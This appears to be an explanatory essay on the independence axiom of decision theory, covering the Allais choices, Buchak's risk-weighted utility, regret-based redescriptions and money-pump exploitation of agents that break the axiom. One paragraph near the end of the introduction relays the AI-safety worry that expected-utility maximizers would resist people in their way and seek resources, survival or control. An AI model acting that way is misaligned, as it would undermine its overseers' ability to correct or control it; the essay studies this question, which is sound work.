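# Should capable AI agents violate the independence axiom, and would that make them safer?

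## What the independence axiom says

The independence axiom is a condition on how an agent ranks gambles. Suppose an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y, and both are then altered so that each has a 40% chance of being replaced by a third gamble, Z. Under the axiom, the agent must still prefer the altered X to the altered Y, whatever Z is. Together with three other conditions, the axiom implies that the agent values every gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Economists have argued over the axiom since 1952, when Maurice Allais presented a pair of choices that many sensible people make and that violate it. AI safety researchers have taken up the argument because much of what they expect from advanced AI systems assumes that those systems will maximize expected utility.

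### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery (or gamble) is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1, and the prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theory assumes that only the final probabilities matter to the agent, so a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of a prize is worth the same as a 25% chance of the prize.

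The standard result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. In its modern form it has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
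- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between Y and pX + (1 − p)Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p above zero.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

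These utilities come from choices between lotteries and don't directly measure how much pleasure an outcome brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

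The same trick gives most of the proof and shows where the proof needs independence. Continuity guarantees that the agent values each outcome xᵢ the same as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability uᵢ and the worst outcome otherwise. In any lottery that yields each xᵢ with probability pᵢ, independence allows us to replace the prizes with these equivalents, one at a time, without changing the lottery's place in the agent's ranking. The result is a lottery between only the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by this sum, which is expected utility. Without independence the replacement step fails, because the agent might value a prize and its equivalent the same on their own but differently inside a larger lottery.

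Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom explicitly. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) shows how von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly when they applied probability mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries. That operation makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is. Jacob Marschak and John Nash were the first to publish the condition explicitly, both in the same journal in 1950.

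The axiom has several versions. One covers only swaps between equally good lotteries and another covers only strict preferences, but these are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) distinguishes the version in the list above from a weaker one that forbids only outright reversals, where the agent prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture of Y and Z to the mixture of X and Z. The weaker version is not enough to yield expected utility, because it allows an agent to prefer X to Y and yet be indifferent between the two mixtures. However, the violations that people find most tempting are outright reversals, so they break the weaker version too.

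### Why anyone would accept it

Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, presents the usual argument for independence using a coin toss. Tails gives the agent Z, and heads gives it either X or Y, whichever it picked before the toss. The pick makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, the agent is in effect choosing between X and Y alone. So the agent seems to have no reason to pick anything but the one it would prefer without the coin toss.

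An older version of this argument relies on the fact that a lottery's outcomes are mutually exclusive. Goods that a person owns together can affect one another's value, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. But only one outcome of a lottery occurs. If the coin lands heads, the person gets X and not Z, so Z can't make X more or less valuable. Paul Samuelson, who had doubted the axiom, accepted it in 1950 after what he called "much brooding" on this point.

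The opposing intuition is that an agent faces the gamble as a whole, so what it is willing to risk on heads may reasonably depend on what tails would have brought, such as a safety net. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write, defends this view and compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, a strong assumption that one can drop and still have a consistent system. The comparison is mathematically fair. An agent that keeps an ordering and a suitable form of continuity but drops independence can still assign a single number to each lottery and choose the lottery with the highest, although that number will not be an average of utilities.

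### Parallel lines

Independence is equivalent to linearity in the probabilities. The expected utility formula multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds the results, so moving one percentage point of probability from a bad outcome to a good one adds the same amount of value whatever the starting probabilities are.

A diagram makes this visible. Take three outcomes, x₁ the worst, x₂ the middle one and x₃ the best. The probabilities sum to one, so p₁ and p₃ settle p₂, and each lottery becomes a point in a triangle, with p₁ along the horizontal axis and p₃ up the vertical. Better lotteries lie up and to the left. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent ranks equally, which for expected utility means all the points where

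p₁u(x₁) + (1 − p₁ − p₃)u(x₂) + p₃u(x₃) = k

for some constant k. Solving for p₃ gives a straight line with slope

[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] / [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

The slope does not depend on the constant k, so the indifference curves are all parallel straight lines. Machina points out that the slope of one curve is therefore enough to determine the agent's preferences over the entire triangle.

The same picture follows from the axiom without any formula. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must also be indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two. The whole segment between X and Y therefore lies on one indifference curve, so the curve is straight. Mixing X and Y with some Z in the same proportion moves the segment towards Z and shrinks it without turning it. The agent must also be indifferent between the new endpoints, so the curve through them is parallel to the old one.

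### The Allais choices

Allais aimed his examples at exactly this property. In the best-known version an agent chooses between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

- A: $1 million for sure.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million, a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C. They prefer A because it guarantees a fortune, while B carries a small risk of leaving them with nothing. With C or D they will probably get nothing, so a slightly smaller chance of D's much larger prize seems better.

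No utility function produces both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

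The two results contradict each other. The proof assumed nothing about u, so no degree of greed or caution about money can reconcile the two choices. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1, choosing A requires u(1) to be above 10/11, and choosing D requires it to be below 10/11.

To see the clash with independence directly, imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
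|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On the last eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The pairs differ only in the first column, which holds $1 million for both A and B and nothing for both C and D. That column is the Z of the axiom, so under the axiom it should not affect the choice. In the triangle, the line from A to B and the line from C to D are parallel, each with a slope of 10. An expected-utility maximizer chooses A and C if its indifference lines are steeper than that, and B and D if they are flatter. To choose A and D, an agent needs indifference curves that are steep near A and flatter near C, which Machina calls fanning out. One rule that can produce such choices is rank-dependent utility, which weights outcomes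 by rank from worst to best as well as by probability.

Most people keep to this pattern even after reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory of choice centres on a closely related axiom, was an exception. He picked A and D when he first saw the problem, then thought it over and decided he had been wrong. Machina cites three experiments, from 1968 and 1974, in which subjects read written arguments for and against the expected-utility answer. The subjects did not move predominantly towards that answer in any of them. These results are evidence about people's considered preferences, but they cannot establish that those preferences are rational, which is the point in dispute.

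The conflict disappears if regret counts as part of the outcome. Someone who gets nothing from B has passed up a certain million, and may mind that more than getting nothing from D. The two "nothings" are then different outcomes, and the algebra above no longer applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the choices as a violation only relative to a description of the outcomes. But with fine enough descriptions, any behaviour satisfies any axiom. Gustafsson therefore proposes limiting the descriptions by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The violator that matters for an argument about independence is an agent that has no regret to avoid, cares only about the money, and still chooses A and D.

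### What independence is not

An agent can be very risk-averse and still satisfy the independence axiom. Ordinary risk aversion comes from a concave utility function, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer devised this idea in the eighteenth century to explain why nobody pays a fortune to play a coin-tossing game whose prize starts at $1 and doubles with every toss until the first head. The game's expected payout is infinite, but Machina calculates that it is worth about $9 to someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility.

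In the triangle, greater risk aversion makes the indifference lines steeper but leaves them parallel. Consider an agent with utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.95 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million. It chooses A over B (0.95 against 0.9455), giving up $390,000 in expected money for safety. It also chooses C over D (0.1045 against 0.10), so it satisfies the axiom. The Allais chooser differs in that its caution depends on the part of the gamble that both options share.

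**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** has a similar name but concerns menus. A traveller who would take the train rather than the bus should not switch to the bus because a flight becomes available. The flight is something the traveller could choose, whereas Z in the independence axiom is a prize that the agent may receive whichever option it picks. An Allais chooser can still satisfy the menu condition. If it gives every lottery a fixed score and picks the highest-scoring one available, adding a lower-scoring option never changes its choice.

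**The sure-thing principle.** Savage wanted a theory for cases where the agent isn't given probabilities, such as elections and horse races. His options are bets that pay different amounts in different states of the world. Under his principle, an agent comparing two bets should ignore the states in which they pay the same. Fishburn and Wakker give an example with three horses. Both bets pay $3 if the first horse wins. One bet pays nothing if the second horse wins and $7 if the third wins, while the other pays $1 and $5. If both bets instead paid $4 on the first horse, the agent would have to keep the same preference between them.

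The sure-thing principle resembles independence but is weaker. Given standard ordering and continuity assumptions, it implies only that the agent adds up a separate value for each state. Those values need not be a single utility function multiplied by probabilities, and Savage needed further axioms to show that they are. Fishburn and Wakker show that the two conditions become equivalent when the probabilities are known and the agent cares only about them and the prizes. Exchanging the prizes of two equally likely states then makes no difference to the agent, so it must value money in the same way in every state. The Allais choices violate both conditions. Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds, are the classic challenge to the sure-thing principle when probabilities are not given.

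### Why it matters for AI

A common argument in AI safety uses the axioms to predict how capable agents will behave. The argument is that a clever trader can exploit an agent that violates the axioms, leading it through a series of deals until it has paid for something it could have kept for free, and that capable agents will avoid this and so behave as expected-utility maximizers. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, another LessWrong essay, draws that conclusion for any agent that consistently tries to steer the future in one direction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem itself does not mention trades or exploitation, so the prediction depends on these extra steps. The prediction matters because many researchers expect a maximizer to resist people who get in its way and to pursue instrumental goals, such as resources, survival or control, which help with many final goals. If the argument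 fails for independence, a capable agent could be something other than an expected-utility maximizer, which raises two questions. The first is whether a capable agent has good reason to violate the axiom and could keep doing so under the pressure of training, competition and its own power to change itself. The second is whether such an agent would seek less power, or take fewer dangerous gambles, than a very cautious expected-utility maximizer.

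## Preferences that break the axiom under known risk

An agent can break the independence axiom and still rank all lotteries in a single order. Economists and philosophers have devised several rules that do this and produce the Allais choices. The best known is rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended a version of it, risk-weighted expected utility, in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Both use the same formula, as Easwaran notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), but Quiggin used it to describe how people choose, while Buchak argues that it is rational to choose that way.

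### How rank-dependent utility works

*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) sets out a less familiar way to compute expected utility. The method orders the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst one, since the agent will get at least that much. Then, for each step up to the next outcome, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by the probability of getting that outcome or a better one.

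Rank-dependent utility follows the same steps but puts each of those probabilities through a risk function r before multiplying:

V = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, xₙ is the best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r(p) is below p for every p between 0 and 1, the agent is cautious, because it gives a possible improvement less weight than its probability.

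Buchak's standard example is an agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. This p² agent values the four Allais lotteries as follows:

- A ($1 million for sure): 1.
- B (89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing): 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- C (11% chance of $1 million): 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D (10% chance of $5 million): 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

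It therefore chooses A over B and D over C. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would value A, B, C and D at 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, and would choose B over A and D over C.

The difference between the two choices comes from ticket 100. Switching from A to B, or from C to D, replaces $1 million with $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and with nothing on ticket 100. The upgrade to $5 million adds 0.10² = 0.01 in both cases. Losing the million on ticket 100 subtracts 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 if all the other tickets win something, but only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021 if tickets 1 to 89 win nothing. The pattern does not require finely tuned utilities, since any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 produces it when the utility of $1 million stays at 1.

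The p² agent values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws. This is because the chance that both draws are at least as good as a given outcome is the square of the chance that one is.

In the triangle diagram, the agent's value for a lottery over these three prizes is (1 − p₁)² + p₃², where p₁ is the chance of nothing and p₃ the chance of $5 million. This is the squared distance from the corner where the agent is certain to get nothing, so the agent's indifference curves are arcs of circles around that corner. The arc through the midpoint of A and B has a slope of 19.9 there, and the arc through the midpoint of C and D has a slope of 2.1. The line joining each pair has a slope of 10, so the agent prefers the safer lottery in the first pair and the riskier one in the second.

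### What the agent still obeys

The p² agent's preferences are complete and transitive, because it gives each lottery one number and prefers the lottery with the higher number. They also respect stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Since r always increases with p, the agent gives every step up at least as much weight in the dominating lottery, and at least one step more, so it prefers that lottery.

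Ranking the outcomes ensures this. Suppose instead that an agent squared each outcome's own probability, and that its utility was linear in dollars. It would value a coin toss between $100 and $101 at about $50, so it would prefer a sure $60 even though the toss always pays at least $100.

Rank-dependent rules also keep part of the independence axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the axioms for these rules still require the agent to ignore what two options have in common, provided that the possible events rank in the same order, from worst to best, under every option compared. The Allais lotteries don't meet that condition, because ticket 100 is the worst ticket in B but one of the best in C.

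### Other rules that relax the axiom

A milder change is to replace independence with betweenness. Under betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between X and Y is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Indifference curves remain straight lines but no longer have to be parallel.

The p² agent also violates betweenness. It is indifferent between $1 million for sure and a 71% chance of $5 million, valuing both at about 1. But it values a coin toss between them at only 0.85, so it would pay to avoid the toss.

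The economist Chew Soo Hong developed a rule that satisfies betweenness, called weighted utility. It gives each outcome a weight w as well as a utility:

V = Σ pᵢw(xᵢ)u(xᵢ) / Σ pᵢw(xᵢ)

Weighted utility is the same as expected utility when all the weights are equal. With the utilities still at 0, 1 and 2, an agent that gives "nothing" a weight of 15 and the other prizes a weight of 1 values A at 1, B at 0.956, C at 0.008 and D at 0.015. It therefore makes the Allais choices, preferring A to B and D to C. Its indifference lines all spread out from a single point outside the triangle.

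Eddie Dekel described the wider family of betweenness preferences in 1986. In this family, the utility function can change with the lottery's value, V, which is the number that solves Σ pᵢu(xᵢ, V) = V, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

Machina had gone further in 1982 by assuming only that preferences change smoothly as probabilities change. Close to any lottery F, such an agent behaves almost like an expected-utility maximizer with a "local" utility function U(x; F). If G is a nearby lottery, then

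V(G) − V(F) ≈ Σ (gᵢ − fᵢ)U(xᵢ; F),

where gᵢ and fᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ in each. For expected utility, the local function is the same everywhere. Machina's hypothesis was that people's local functions become more risk-averse as the lotteries improve, which makes the indifference curves fan out.

Most of these rules began as attempts to describe what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes Machina's theory as descriptive, along with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. This matters for evaluating an AI system. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that a score for how closely an agent follows prospect theory would measure its fit to human behaviour, not the quality of its decisions.

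Buchak's theory is the most developed attempt to turn such a rule into a norm. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility forbids reasonable preferences, but they defend weighted utility over her theory because they think a rational agent should satisfy betweenness.

### The case for judging a gamble as a whole

Buchak starts from the idea that two agents can avoid the same risk for different reasons. Her Stanford Encyclopedia article compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very good upside. Expected utility theory has to represent both with the same concave utility function, although only one values the second cup less than the first.

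Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximizer chooses it. An agent with r(p) = p² values it at 3.10 and chooses the stable job. Both agents assign the same utilities and probabilities to the outcomes, but they differ over how much the chance of a better outcome can make up for the risk of a worse one.

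For Buchak, an agent's attitude to risk is a third attitude, alongside its utilities and probabilities, and the agent must settle it to choose among risky means to its ends. She sees no reason why weighting each possible gain by exactly its probability should be the only rational way to do this, so long as a better outcome always counts in a gamble's favour.

This also gives the p² agent an answer to Samuelson's argument that mutually exclusive outcomes cannot affect one another's value. She can grant that $1 million is worth the same whatever else might have happened. But the same chance of winning it can add more to one gamble than to another, for example by raising the worst possible result. Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that part of a gamble has no fixed value apart from the whole, and that insisting otherwise assumes the point in dispute.

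The argument answers the charge that an agent who violates the axiom must have inconsistent values. But Buchak claims only that violating it is rationally permissible, and she holds that expected-utility maximizers are rational too. So even if she is right, we can't yet conclude which kind of agent a capable AI would or should be.

### Objections to Buchak's theory

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that risk-weighted values are bad estimates. Suppose two bets each yield 100 units of utility, one on heads and the other on tails. An expected-utility maximizer values each at 50, and the p² agent values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the maximizer and 6,250 for the p² agent, so the p² agent's estimates are worse. Buchak replies that the value of a gamble ranks it as a means to an end rather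 than forecasting what it will yield, and that an agent may reasonably care more about errors concerning bad outcomes than good ones. The reply is fair, since no one expects a cautious buyer's highest price to be an unbiased forecast.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs raises a more practical objection. An expected-utility maximizer can simplify a complicated decision by replacing any group of possibilities with their average, but the p² agent often can't. For example, it values a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility at 5/9. It values an equal chance of 0 or 1 at 1/4, but if it replaces those two outcomes in the original gamble with a single outcome worth 1/4, the value of the whole gamble falls to 4/9. Buchak shows that the agent can still simplify when the groups do not overlap in rank, as when every outcome in one group is worse than every outcome in the other. She accepts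 the remaining difficulty as a drawback of her theory. Briggs also argues that such agents do badly when they make several choices in a row, which is the subject of the money-pump arguments.

Thoma and Weisberg use this sensitivity to grouping to challenge the theory's main example. Because grouping matters, an agent using Buchak's rule has to consider final outcomes, including everything it cares about. Winning $1 million is not a final outcome, because the winner may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or be luckier than expected. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on the prize's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This background risk is small, because the utility of $1 million is five times the standard deviation.

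With that change, the p² agent values A at 0.887 and B at 0.900, and still prefers D to C. It now chooses as an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would. Because A's outcome is no longer certain, B's extra 1% chance of a bad result matters less to the agent.

Thoma and Weisberg then tried other powers of p. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent again makes the Allais choices for powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9. At 0.19 the power must be between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.2 they found none that works. Even squaring p makes an agent quite cautious. If its utility were linear in dollars, it would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $299.

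Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that the curve for a million dollars should have a high peak and a long, thin tail of bad outcomes instead of a bell shape, because the money mainly makes the worst outcomes less likely. With strongly skewed curves and a smaller gap between the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, the p² agent makes the Allais choices with standard deviations up to about 0.17. She adds that people in thought experiments treat the million as good in itself, and that the same pattern appears in studies that use health instead of money. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

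The face-value reply preserves the claim that the preference is reasonable in an idealized case, but it does not show that an agent would often act on it. If Thoma and Weisberg are right, the p² agent departs from expected utility as in the Allais paradox only when one gamble is large compared with everything else that could go well or badly for the agent.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, raises a similar doubt about repeated choices. Suppose the p² agent, again with utility linear in dollars, can toss a coin to win $150 or lose $100. It values one toss at −$37.50, so it refuses. But the total from a hundred independent tosses has a mean of $2,500 and a standard deviation of $1,250, and the agent values the series at about $1,800. If it evaluates its choices as one plan, it accepts the tosses, much as an expected-utility maximizer would. It could keep refusing by evaluating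 each toss separately, but Thoma argues that allowing this undermines the theory's claim to describe a steady attitude to risk.

### Writing regret into the outcomes

Defenders of the axiom can reply that people who make the Allais choices don't violate it, because regret is part of the outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) formalizes this reply.

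Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so these choices violate independence if the outcomes are defined as amounts of money.

Koch and colleagues then expand the description of each outcome to include which option the agent chose, what that option paid and what the other would have paid. The agent's utility is the money it receives plus 1 − e^(−λd), where d is what its option paid minus what the other would have paid. This term is slightly positive when the chosen option paid more and steeply negative when it paid less. If λ is at least 0.003 and the lotteries are independent, maximizing expected utility produces both popular choices. The agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over these fuller outcomes.

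The reply works because the added 75% is no longer the same outcome in both options. In one, it is choosing the $4,000 gamble and getting nothing, and in the other, it is choosing the $3,000 gamble and getting nothing. The axiom therefore does not apply to the pair.

This formula is hard to believe as psychology. With λ = 0.003, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 counts as much as losing about $163,000. A gentler formula might fix that, but a deeper problem is that the agent's choices among lotteries can be circular. Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. An agent that only wants its option to beat the alternative chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, with a 5/9 chance of winning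 each time. Its preferences over the fuller outcomes are still transitive, because "the first lottery instead of the second" and "the first lottery instead of the third" are different outcomes.

Drawing on earlier results, Koch and colleagues also prove that choices between pairs of lotteries are guaranteed to be transitive only if the part of utility that depends on both payoffs adds the same amount to each option. That part then cancels out, leaving ordinary expected utility, which cannot produce the Allais choices. A regret-based explanation that keeps independence must therefore allow some intransitive choices between lotteries over the actual prizes.

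The p² agent, by contrast, is always transitive over prizes and breaks independence. It also ignores what the other option would have paid, so its choice never depends on whether a single draw decides both lotteries. The regretful agent's choice might, so changing this could tell the two kinds of agent apart.

There is little evidence on whether people who make the Allais choices resemble the p² agent. Buchak cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people made those choices with health outcomes. Seven of the 14 explained both choices. Of those seven, two gave reasons that fit rank-dependent weighting, two seemed to change what they counted as a loss, and three did some of each.

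Pettigrew offers a redescription that also covers the p² agent, in which each outcome's utility depends on the gamble it belongs to and its rank there. In lottery B, the new utilities are 0 for nothing, 1.09 for $1 million and 0.2 for $5 million. Their expected value is 0.9901, exactly as before. But the agent now seems to like $5 million less than $1 million as a prize in B, although it would always take $5 million over $1 million. Buchak's stronger objection is that these rankings aren't stable. Subtracting 2 from all the original utilities changes none of the agent's choices, but the new utilities become −3.98, −1.09 and 0, with $5 million now ranked highest. Because the ranking of the prizes can reverse while the agent's choices stay the same, the new utilities cannot be measuring how much the agent wants each prize.

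Helzner explains how the philosopher Isaac Levi kept the axiom without redescribing anything. Levi gave up completeness, allowing an agent's preferences to have gaps. If the agent has not settled exactly how good $1 million is compared with $5 million, either option in each Allais pair may be permissible, and picking A and D need not reveal a preference that breaks independence. This doesn't help with the p² agent, which has a definite preference in each pair.

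Unlimited redescription would leave the axiom with no content. If the outcomes of each option in each menu get their own labels, we can assign a utility of 1 to the outcomes of the chosen options and 0 to the rest, and every agent then maximizes expected utility. The philosopher John Broome raised another problem with redescription. The agent would need preferences over impossible things, such as a lottery that pays "nothing, after turning down a sure million" in a situation where nobody offered it a million.

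The axiom rules out choices again only if there is a limit on which differences between outcomes count. Koch and colleagues state one such limit as a separate axiom, under which the agent does not care what the options it rejected would have paid. Under a stronger version, the agent also does not care which option it chose, and the Allais choices again violate independence. Both conditions restrict what an agent may care about, so neither follows from consistency alone. The p² agent cares only about the prizes and their probabilities, so it satisfies both conditions and its choices are real violations of independence.

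## How an agent that breaks the axiom can be exploited

The p² agent can be exploited when it learns something partway through a lottery and then has another choice to make. By then it may no longer want to do what it planned, and it will pay to deal with the conflict. This problem doesn't arise when the agent picks a lottery and just waits for the result.

### A change of mind partway through

The draw in the Allais lotteries A and B can be split into two steps. First the agent learns whether its ticket is one of the first 89 or one of the last eleven. It gets $1 million if the ticket is one of the first 89. Otherwise it chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Planning to take the sure million gives the agent lottery A, and planning to gamble gives it lottery B.

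Before the draw, the p² agent values these plans at 1 and 0.9901, so it plans to take the million. If its ticket turns out to be one of the last eleven, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, while the million is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers to gamble.

The agent's utilities and risk function stay the same, but ruling out the first 89 tickets changes the weights. The weight on the upgrade to $5 million rises from 0.01 to 0.83, and the weight on losing the million on ticket 100 rises from 0.0199 to 0.17.

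An expected-utility maximizer cannot reverse like this. It values each plan at 0.89 × u(1) plus 0.11 times the expected utility of the option it will choose on the last eleven tickets, so the plan with the better option on those tickets is always the better plan.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* why every Allais chooser, like the p² agent, must reverse a plan somewhere. If we split lotteries C and D in the same way, the first 89 tickets pay nothing and the last eleven offer the same choice as in A and B. An Allais chooser plans to take the million in the A–B tree and to gamble in the C–D tree. If it considers only what can still happen, it will make the same choice on the last eleven tickets in both trees, and so break one of its plans. The weighted-utility agent from the previous section values the gamble on those tickets at only 0.8, so it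 takes the million in both trees. This breaks its plan to gamble in the C–D tree.

### The naive chooser pays twice

A naive chooser starts the plan it currently likes best without considering whether it will follow through. Suppose a naive p² agent holds a contract for lottery B, so it will get the gamble if its ticket is one of the last eleven. A trader offers to replace the gamble with a sure million for a small fee. If we measure fees in utility, a fee of c lowers the utility of every outcome by c, and the agent's value for any lottery also falls by c. The agent will therefore pay up to 0.0099 for the change. Suppose it pays 0.005.

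If the ticket is one of the first 89, the agent gets the million it would have had anyway, minus the fee. If the ticket is one of the last eleven, the trader offers to change the contract back for another 0.005. The agent would pay up to 0.65, so it accepts. It now has the gamble it started with and has paid two fees. Whichever ticket it holds, it would have been better off refusing to trade.

This loss is weak evidence against the agent's preferences, because the agent could have avoided it by thinking ahead. A fair test has to give the agent foresight and full knowledge of the offers to come, because losing money to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

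### The sophisticated chooser pays once

A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It does this by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last choice and then treating that as settled when it considers the previous one.

Suppose a sophisticated p² agent holds a contract that pays $1 million whatever its ticket is. The agent knows that if its ticket is one of the last eleven, a trader will offer to swap the million for the gamble at no charge, and that it will accept. Keeping the contract therefore amounts to holding lottery B, which the agent values at 0.9901.

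Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the later offer for a fee, c. If the agent pays, it gets the million minus the fee for certain, which is worth 1 − c. It will pay any fee below 0.0099 to bind itself this way, even though it could get the full million for certain by turning down both offers.

The p² agent can't make its later self refuse the gamble, so paying looks like the best it could do. *Money-Pump Arguments* grants that the first choice looks rational given the agent's preferences, but replies that the argument is aimed at the preferences themselves. The free million is out of reach only because of what the agent itself will want on the last eleven tickets, not because of any outside threat. The agent knew the whole sequence in advance and paid for something it could have kept for free, so this counts as a money pump.

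### Refusing free information

Someone can also use the same tree to make the agent pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell it first, for free, whether its ticket is one of the last eleven. If the ticket is one of them, the agent will choose B after hearing so, and otherwise both lotteries pay $1 million. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to choosing B, which the agent values at 0.9901, while choosing now gives it A, which it values at 1. The agent declines the offer, and would pay up to 0.0099 to avoid hearing the answer.

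Elga and Gustafsson (2026) generalize this in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. Their method works on any sophisticated agent that prefers X to Y now but knows that it will like Y at least as much as X once it learns the answer to some question, whatever that answer is. Such an agent will pay a small fee to avoid learning the answer. Elga and Gustafsson use the method against agents that dislike unknown probabilities, but it also works on the p² agent.

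Expected-utility maximizers never pay to avoid free information, given some conditions. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The information must cost nothing, and the agent must be certain that it will process it rationally. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a after learning e. Then

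Σ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) EU(a | e).

The left side is the value of learning the answer first and then choosing the best option. The right side is the value of picking one option now and keeping it whatever the answer. Choosing separately for each answer can't lower the average value, and it raises it whenever some answer would change the agent's choice.

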